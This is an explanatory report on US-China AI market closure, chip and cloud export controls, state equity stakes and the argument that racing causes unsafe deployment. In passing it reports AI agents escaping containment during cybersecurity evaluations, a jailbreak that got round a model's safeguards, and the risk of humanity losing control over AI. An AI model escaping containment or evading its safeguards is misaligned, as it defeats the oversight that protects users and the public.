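# Racing between state-backed national AI industries and the risk of unsafe deployment

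## What closed markets, industrial policy and racing mean

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a national industry. They subsidise their own firms, restrict what rival countries may buy, and press companies at home to replace foreign chips and models with domestic ones. The United States and China do this on the largest scale, but Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, describes the European Union, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also spending heavily on AI. Many governments speak of "sovereign AI", meaning models, compute or data under a state's own control. Aaronson prefers the term "AI nationalism" because the policies focus on the nation that adopts them and can discriminate against foreign firms.

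Critics fear that such policies turn commercial rivalry into an arms race that leads developers to release AI systems before they are safe. This fear combines several claims about markets, incentives and engineering, and some could be true even if others are false.

### The layers of the AI industry

An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers, and a government can intervene at any link. The chain starts with chipmaking. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and a packaging plant then joins processor and memory into a working unit. The chips are the next link. AI developers mostly use graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once. Data centres house, power and cool these chips, and cloud companies rent out the capacity. Developers use this compute (chips, data centres and electricity together)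 to train models, the general-purpose systems that write text or software. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, are the last link. The economists Gambacorta and Shreeti also count training data as a link in this chain.

Very few companies can do the early steps in the AI supply chain. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the Dutch firm ASML supplies the lithography machines for every maker of AI accelerator chips, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has about 90 percent of the contracts for the most advanced chips, and the American designer Nvidia has over 80 percent of the market for AI graphics processors.

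Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in most of the layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A single supplier gives 10,000 and four equal suppliers give 2,500. American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000 and advanced packaging 8,100, while cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models only about 1,150. The model layer is much more concentrated when measured by the developer's nationality. That index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 (on figures for part of the year), because firms in the United States and China now make most frontier models.

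A closed market is a national market largely shut to foreign suppliers, either by its own government's laws or pressure or by another government's export bans. The degree of closure varies between layers of the AI industry. American rules keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers, but the OECD still puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025 at 54 percent, compared with 28 percent for the Chinese firm Huawei.

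Models cross the border even more easily, especially open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Akimitsu cautions that this figure covers only one platform at one time. But the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) also found that such models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The American market is therefore open to Chinese models, even though the Chinese market is partly closed to American chips.

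Closing a layer can hurt even when the input is cheap. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. Akimitsu reasons that a price rise passes through in proportion to the input's share of cost, so if an input makes up a thousandth of the cost, doubling its price makes the product about a tenth of a percent more expensive. But a factory that needs gallium and has none cannot make the chip at any price. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

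Markets are still far from completely closed. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, American chip designers and cloud firms depend on Asian factories, which in turn depend on foreign equipment and materials. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, describes the chip supply chain as gradually splitting into an American-led system and a Chinese one.

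### Industrial policy and its instruments

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define industrial policy as government action that sets out to change the structure of an economy for some public goal. It always involves a choice, since the government promotes one activity and leaves another alone. For AI the chosen activity may be chipmaking, data centres or models. The main instruments are these:

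- Subsidies and tax credits lower a firm's cost of building factories or doing research, as the American CHIPS Act does for semiconductors.
- Equity stakes give a firm capital and make the state a part-owner.
- Public inputs, such as government supercomputers, datasets, land and training, supply what firms would otherwise have to buy.
- State purchases give a firm a customer it can count on.
- Tariffs, quotas and bans make foreign products dearer or keep them out.
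- Local-content rules and informal pressure steer domestic buyers towards domestic goods.
- Export controls forbid firms to supply a product or service to foreigners, or require a licence for it.
- Exemptions from regulation spare favoured firms a cost that others bear.

Relaxing regulation can affect safety directly, because safety rules are among the regulations a government can relax. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on several countries' policies, finds that support for the AI industry often comes with weak regulation.

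A national champion is a firm that a government supports because it considers the firm's success a national interest. One standard economic reason for such support is security. A company that buys the cheapest foreign chip has no reason to consider the security its whole country would gain from a domestic source, so the government may subsidize one.

Industrial policy can leave markets open. Juhász and colleagues find that present-day policies typically promote exports rather than shelter the home market. A government can subsidise a firm that sells everywhere and buys its parts abroad. An export control, by contrast, closes a foreign market to the home country's own suppliers.

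### Competition, races and arms races

In ordinary competition, a firm wins by offering something better or cheaper, even if it arrives late. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, report that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Coinbase chose on price, regardless of who had released a model first. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly describes the whole AI rivalry as motivated by profit, with success measured by revenue and market share.

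A race is a contest in which the reward depends on arriving before a rival, so speed has value apart from the quality of the product. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patents for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Bell received the patent and built a very successful company on it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) adds the condition that a firm must be able to gain a lead, which is the distance in capability or time between the front-runner and the next competitor. If past research doesn't improve a firm's current chance of a discovery, no firm ever has a lead, and all of them compete hard to the end. If leads do exist, a follower that cannot jump ahead drops out, even if its chance of winning is nearly as good as the leader's.

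Many contests reward speed only in part. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies, or labs, that compete for a commercial prize, and gives lab n the following probability of winning it:

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σₘ e^(−κTₘ)

Tₙ is the month in which lab n reaches the goal, and the sum runs over all the labs. The number κ (kappa) sets how much arriving early helps. At κ = 0, every lab has the same chance of winning, whenever it arrives. At a very high κ, the first to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075, at which a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that arrive together then has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrived together. The value comes from fitting the model to an assumed speed of development, so it is an illustration rather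 than a measurement of an actual market.

In an arms race, each state builds up its arms because the other does, and judges its security by its position relative to the other. The standard example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a far stronger type of battleship, and Germany sped up its own construction. By 1910 Britain was alarmed enough to have funded more ships.

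Some scholars define an arms race more strictly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a test from Michael Wallace's 1979 work on arms races. Military spending on both sides must grow abnormally fast, at more than 10 percent a year against a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent, and the rivalry must drive the growth. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) likewise distinguishes a reciprocal build-up from parallel modernisation, in which two states buy similar things for their own reasons. Scharre prefers to call AI rivalry a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own security leave others less secure. Whether AI rivalry counts as an arms race is disputed.

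### Unsafe deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system into use, including inside the company that built it. A deployment is unsafe if it happens before anyone has tested the system for dangers and reduced them to a level that the developer or regulator would accept without competitive pressure. This definition does not depend on whether the system actually causes harm.

The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, shows how one might apply such a standard. The programme planned 103 tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition but carried out 33, under what government investigators called "schedule pressures". Scharre recounts that the same condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The original test plan is a fair guide to how much testing the programme would have required with more time.

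Harm can also occur before public release. *Sovereign Agents*, Ben Hayum's report for the think tank CNAS, notes that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations.

National borders offer little protection from unsafe deployment abroad. A company that runs a foreign open-weight model takes on whatever risks the foreign developer accepted, and the House Committee on Homeland Security warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Scharre worries that an accident with a military system could cause unintended escalation between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the most extreme possibility, that humanity loses control over AI.

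Gan calls the resulting distortion the hazard externality, meaning the danger from one competitor's speed that falls on others and that the competitor therefore ignores. In the model, each of N similar labs counts only 1/N of the danger its speed adds but keeps the full benefit of finishing earlier. Gan models companies in one country, but the same arithmetic would fit a government that counts only harm to its own citizens.

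### The argument in four premises

The argument that closed, state-backed AI industries lead to unsafe deployment runs as follows.

1. Closure and state backing raise the stake each side has in its own industry winning.
2. A higher stake moves effort from safety to speed.
3. Less safety effort leads developers to deploy systems before they are safe.
4. Closure also removes restraints that an open market supplies, such as shared findings, common customers and common standards.

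Premises 1 to 3 form a chain of argument that fails if any one of them is false. Premise 4 would matter even if closure left the stakes unchanged, but lost restraints do harm only if weaker safety effort leads to unsafe deployment. All four premises need a comparison with an open market. In Gan's model, labs race hard within a single country with no foreign rival, so haste at an American or Chinese company is evidence against closure only if it exceeds what open competition would have produced.

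In race models, enmity measures how much a competitor minds a rival winning safely. If a competitor values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, it values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0 it does not mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. In these terms, Premise 1 is that closed markets and state backing raise enmity. Comparing budgets, contracts and official reasoning from before and after a market closed would help test this. In politics, a rise in enmity might look like the shift that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes, in which policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security come to see regulatory choices as questions of national survival. The premise would be in doubt if protected firms cared less about foreign rivals because they keep their home customers whoever wins.

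The evidence that racing shifts priorities from safety to speed varies in strength. A formal model can show that the shift follows from certain assumptions, and an experiment can test whether people in a race behave that way. Officials sometimes state the motive outright. Lawfare quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system pursues the aims people intend. His statement is good evidence of what he wants, but not of what engineers then did. Expert opinion is less direct evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous respondent blames race dynamics for increased lobbying for deregulation, but this is one person's account rather than a measurement. A dated record of a developer cutting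 its tests after a rival's advance would be much stronger evidence.

If safety budgets held steady as rivalry intensified, that would be only limited evidence against premise 2, because speed can add danger even when safety's share of compute is fixed. In Gan's model, labs always give 5 percent of their compute to safety, but a faster lab reaches each level of capability after fewer months of safety research.

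Case histories are needed to test premise 3, which links effort to outcome. Each failure that a skipped test would have caught, as with the V-22, supports the premise. It is weaker if regulators, customers or later checks catch the dangers anyway, or if the skipped tests had never found much. Scharre notes that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to field robust equipment, so even they resist haste to some extent.

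The restraints in premise 4 need separate tests. Gan offers a theoretical reason to think that shared findings slow a race. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research adds, so all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But actual releases are late and incomplete, and Gan's model omits foreign rivals. Evidence that common customers restrain developers would be a release that a developer delayed or changed because foreign buyers or regulators objected. On standards, Aaronson expects discriminatory rules to reduce trust among nations, and it would support this if governments abandoned joint safety testing after a market closed. Any sign that open markets never supplied much restraint, or that the restraint outlasts closure, would count against the premise. Chinese open-weight models have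 spread through American companies while the chip restrictions remain in force, so at least some findings still cross the border.

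## How the American and Chinese AI markets closed to each other

Open-weight models still pass between the United States and China, but the best chips mostly don't, and since November 2026 Chinese companies have been losing access to data centres abroad as well. How the markets closed bears on the first premise, that closure raises each side's stake in its own industry. If each government closed its market in response to the other, every round of restrictions would give both a reason for another, and the process would have more momentum than if each acted for its own reasons.

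### Chips

In May 2019 the United States put one Chinese company, Huawei, on a list of foreign firms that Americans may supply only under licence. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the restrictions to all of China by requiring a licence to export the fastest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the equipment that makes advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier models, civilian as well as military.

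The 2022 rule identified restricted chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly, so they fell outside the rule. A year later BIS rewrote the definition to cover them. It also tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, extended them to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them.

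In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20 too. It agreed in July to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China in return for them. But China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia on 31 July to ask whether the H20 contained hidden functions for tracking the chip or switching it off. Nvidia denied that it did, but Chinese officials went on to discourage companies from buying it.

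The same happened with the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, the United States barred its export to China until 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. The change followed trade negotiations between the two governments. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalised the change in January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but now agreed to judge each application on its merits.

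According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter of H200 chips must show that those it sends to China will have no more than half the total processing power of those it ships to American customers for use in the United States. It must also confirm that no chips will reach military users. The sales carry a 25 percent tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a company that installs AI hardware. By May 2026 American officials had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

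Chinese officials then delayed the chips. In July they told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. That month, Liu (2026) reported in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* that, according to market sources, the government was directly pressuring AI companies to use more domestic chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first approvals in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

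By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval to enter the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already cleared American export controls. AsiaOne's sources say that several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s and that small quantities have come in through intermediaries. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China, though it holds some American licences.

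Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than their government lets in. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow into China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with American rules. At list price, those orders are worth more than $35 billion.

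Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen steeply, but estimates of the drop differ. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites chief executive Jensen Huang's figure of about 95 percent before the controls. It also cites the brokerage Bernstein's figure for 2025 and forecast for 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a higher 2025 estimate, close to the OECD's, from the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research.

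| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | not given | Huang |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 55% | not given | Hutong Research |
| 2025 | 54% | 28% | OECD |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 8% | about 50% | Bernstein |

The starting figure comes from a man who argues for more exports, and a high figure makes the controls look costly. The two estimates for 2025 differ on Huawei as well as Nvidia, so they probably count different chips or measure the market differently. Bernstein's own figures imply that Nvidia's share will fall from 40 to 8 percent, and it would be a mistake to combine the two sources and report a fall from 55 to 8. Bernstein made its forecast in June at the latest, before news of the $35 billion order. If Chinese officials let Nvidia fill that order, its share could end up well above 8 percent,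 though perhaps not until 2027.

How well Huawei can fill the gap is also uncertain. Industry analysts told the Associated Press that its Ascend 950 chips are roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, but Reuters reports that the H200 has capabilities Chinese alternatives have yet to match, especially when used with Nvidia's software. Supply is a more immediate limit. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading foundry, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and that buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

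The American side may soon close further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales, but an act of Congress would stop a president from allowing them as part of a negotiation, as happened with the H200. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects the push to a scandal that raised national-security concerns about Huang, who lost his post over it for part of November.

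### Cloud computing

Chinese companies that can't import chips can rent them in overseas data centres, in Malaysia or Thailand for example, and use them over the internet. They have done this increasingly since 2022. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

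Since November 2023, American law has required exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, after its decision not to enforce a different rule had caused a year of confusion. But a Chinese customer could still rent chips owned by a Malaysian or Indonesian company.

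*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing developer Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. He also claimed that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Huang disagreed with Kratsios's account, as Stan reports in *White House* (2026).

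Nvidia acted before the government did. By early November, it had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The government's rule took effect on 19 November. It regulates the supply of chips to data centres rather than the rental of compute from them. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

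BIS measures significance by total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The limit is a combined 12 million for the chips that serve such customers at one site or across linked sites. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. The H100 has the same score, so the capacity one data centre may provide without a licence is less than a thousandth of the overseas capacity that the Institute for Progress counted.

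Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a business that must keep buying new American chips.

The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Whatever its security merits, the exemption gives American firms an advantage in a market that Chinese customers are being forced to leave.

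BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and it calls the chips "super intelligence" technology. So the officials responsible for national strategy treated rented compute as a strategic good. This is some evidence for the first premise, but it doesn't show how much weight they gave to commercial success itself.

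Chinese firms expect the rule to slow them down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that it could lengthen development of a future Hunyuan model and that it "sets everyone back in China". A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might cut its long-term data-centre target. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute.

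These forecasts date from the first days of the rule and come from companies with an interest in either playing down the harm or stressing it. Cancelled and paused deals are firmer evidence. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot gave up an agreement to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days of the announcement. Bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

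The closure of the cloud layer will hurt some Chinese developers more than others. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed because they invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. China may therefore end up with fewer independent developers, and those that remain would depend more on domestic chips and on the government, which allocates imports.

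### Models

China restricts foreign models mainly through its rules on information. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must follow content rules, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also submit a security assessment and register the algorithm with the internet regulator. The regulator can have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules. China's internet filters already block ChatGPT. Apple, which uses OpenAI's models elsewhere, turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China.

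The measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese firm may therefore download an American open-weight model and build on it. In 2023, for example, the start-up 01.AI based its Yi model on the architecture of Meta's Llama.

American developers also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking software connections from there. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data, and that they could use its models to advance their own. These limits are company policy, and no American statute requires them. American companies can also use Chinese open-weight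 models without breaking any national law.

For most of this period, the US government restricted chip exports by law but let AI companies decide who could use their models. In June 2026, it intervened directly in decisions about model access.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models that share the same underlying system. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that restrict what it will do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, only to trusted partners. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage in the wrong hands without its safeguards.

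Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so the ban applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Toronto.

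Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic did not try to separate users by nationality. Doing so in an evening would have been hard, since many customers reach Claude through other companies' software, which sends requests automatically. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) calls the directive the first export control to target specific AI models.

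The two sides gave different accounts of why it happened. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, but that it understood the government to be concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Testers from the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal way round them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. It said that if regulators held every company to the standard applied to Fable 5,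 nearly all new releases would stop.

The government's case is less well documented. Two days after the order, a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The German broadcaster DW also attributes the order to vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. Neither account includes enough technical detail to show whether the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintained.

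In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the remaining export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter. According to the letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a licence is "no longer required" for exports of either model, including deemed exports. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly described officials spending two weeks with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

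The episode is a poor example of closure against China. The order covered Britons and Indians as much as Chinese citizens, and Anthropic's own terms already excluded Chinese companies. Both sides argued about a safety defect, not market share. If anything, the government used an export control to halt a deployment it considered unsafe, which is the opposite of what the argument about racing predicts. But the order showed that officials can close the model layer within hours and without new legislation. Foreign customers now know that they could lose an American model overnight, which gives their governments a reason to want models of their own.

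Three weeks later, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building Kimi K3, a model that had just impressed Silicon Valley, partly by distillation from Fable. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. He alleged that Moonshot ran an internal platform for this and kept switching its means of access to avoid detection. If he meant Fable 5, Moonshot would have had little time, because the public had access to that model for at most three weeks, in two separate periods, before K3 came out. The accusation still gives American companies and officials another reason to keep Chinese users out, although those users were already breaking the rules if he is right.

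### Does each closure provoke the next?

In a spiral, each side would respond quickly to the other's restrictions with its own, and easing by one would encourage easing by the other. Some exchanges look just like this. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of the fast memory used in AI chips and added about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its blacklist. The next day China banned exports of gallium and two other minerals to the United States.

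A second exchange began in September 2025, when BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic components. After the two presidents met at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. The American suspension began on 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). China also suspended the gallium ban. Both governments had reacted quickly to each other, but over minerals and blacklists rather than whether to let in each other's AI products.

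AI chips followed a different pattern. When the United States allowed exports of the H20 and then the H200, China bought less freely than before. A simple spiral of restrictions can't explain this, because it should reverse when one side eases its restrictions.

One explanation is that China would have replaced Nvidia anyway. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, and its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to source 70 percent of core components and key materials at home by 2025. Both came well before the 2022 controls and before the United States acted against Huawei. The way Chinese officials rationed the H200 also looks more like industrial policy than revenge. They let in some chips for training models, where domestic chips are weakest, and reserved the easier job of running models for Chinese suppliers.

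But if Huang's figure is even roughly right, Nvidia still held almost the whole market seven years into the plan, so ambition alone had displaced very little of its business. The Associated Press dates the rush towards self-sufficiency from 2019, when the United States cut off Huawei, and Nvidia's large losses came after 2022. Huawei's chips improved over the same period, so the controls don't explain the whole shift. But they did push customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia towards Huawei, and they gave the government a strong argument for self-reliance.

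The American approvals probably did little to weaken that argument, because they were so easy to reverse. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July. It banned the H200, then sold access to it after a trade negotiation. A buyer who sees this will want the chips now and a domestic supplier for later. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, draws a similar lesson from Huang's troubles, which is that China can't rely on the goodwill of individual American business leaders. Later American approvals did not reverse the move towards self-reliance in chips that the restrictions had prompted.

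China's closures have had less visible influence on the United States. Most American tightening since 2022 has aimed to close gaps in earlier American rules. The A800 led to the 2023 revision, and the use of foreign data centres led to the November 2026 rule. Introl records that the House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill against remote access in January, the same month that BIS eased the rules for the H200 and well before the unsold chips in Hong Kong made news. The American government has justified its restrictions by citing Chinese capability and circumvention, and has hardly mentioned China's refusal to buy.

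The case for a spiral is even weaker for models. China's registration rules grew out of its control of public speech. American developers acted on their own commercial and security concerns, and the June 2026 order arose from a dispute with an American company. Chinese open-weight models have kept gaining American users, as the Coinbase example and the OpenRouter figures show. If closure spread easily from one layer to the next, these models would be an obvious target, but the American market is still open to them even though American lawmakers have voiced suspicion.

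The Blackwell ban, if it becomes law, will test whether the closure can ease. Chinese developers are now short of compute both at home and abroad, and 600,000 useful chips are waiting in Hong Kong. If Chinese officials keep the chips there, they will slow their own AI companies to protect their chipmakers, which would suggest that they value self-reliance more than near-term AI progress. If they let the chips in, they will have eased the closure to keep pace with American developers.

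## How governments back national AI industries

Chinese officials are delaying Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong, which protects chipmakers in which the state has invested heavily. The United States has also begun buying shares in American chipmakers. Such support may give governments a larger stake in winning and lower firms' costs of moving quickly. The terms of the support may matter more than the amount, because private companies spend far more than governments. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, puts infrastructure spending by the largest American cloud companies at over $300 billion in 2025. Aaronson cites an estimate of $3.1 billion for US government spending on AI research and development in 2024.

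### American support

The largest American subsidies go to chipmaking. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and equip factories. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, which makes advanced processors in the United States, instead of only awarding it funding. It would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. According to Intel, the $8.9 billion came from government funding it had already been awarded but not yet received: $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the Defense Department with secure chips.

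Intel got money it was already expecting, but on different terms. The US government gave up its rights to claw back an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the resulting profits. It took no board seat and no right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. However, if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which discourages Intel from selling the foundry.

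Many smaller deals followed the same model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* counts 30 deals worth $26.7 billion between January 2025 and mid-2026, 17 of them by the Commerce Department. Jefferies' later *When Washington Takes a Stake* counts 37 deals worth about $27.6 billion. Chips and critical minerals account for more than 80 percent of that value, so less than 20 percent can have gone to companies that develop AI models. In July 2026 the Commerce Department planned to require equity from seven more technology companies in return for federal funding (Nitzberg 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*).

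The US government may also take stakes in AI developers. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates. It also describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares and in which Anthropic was not taking part. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give up a 5 percent stake.

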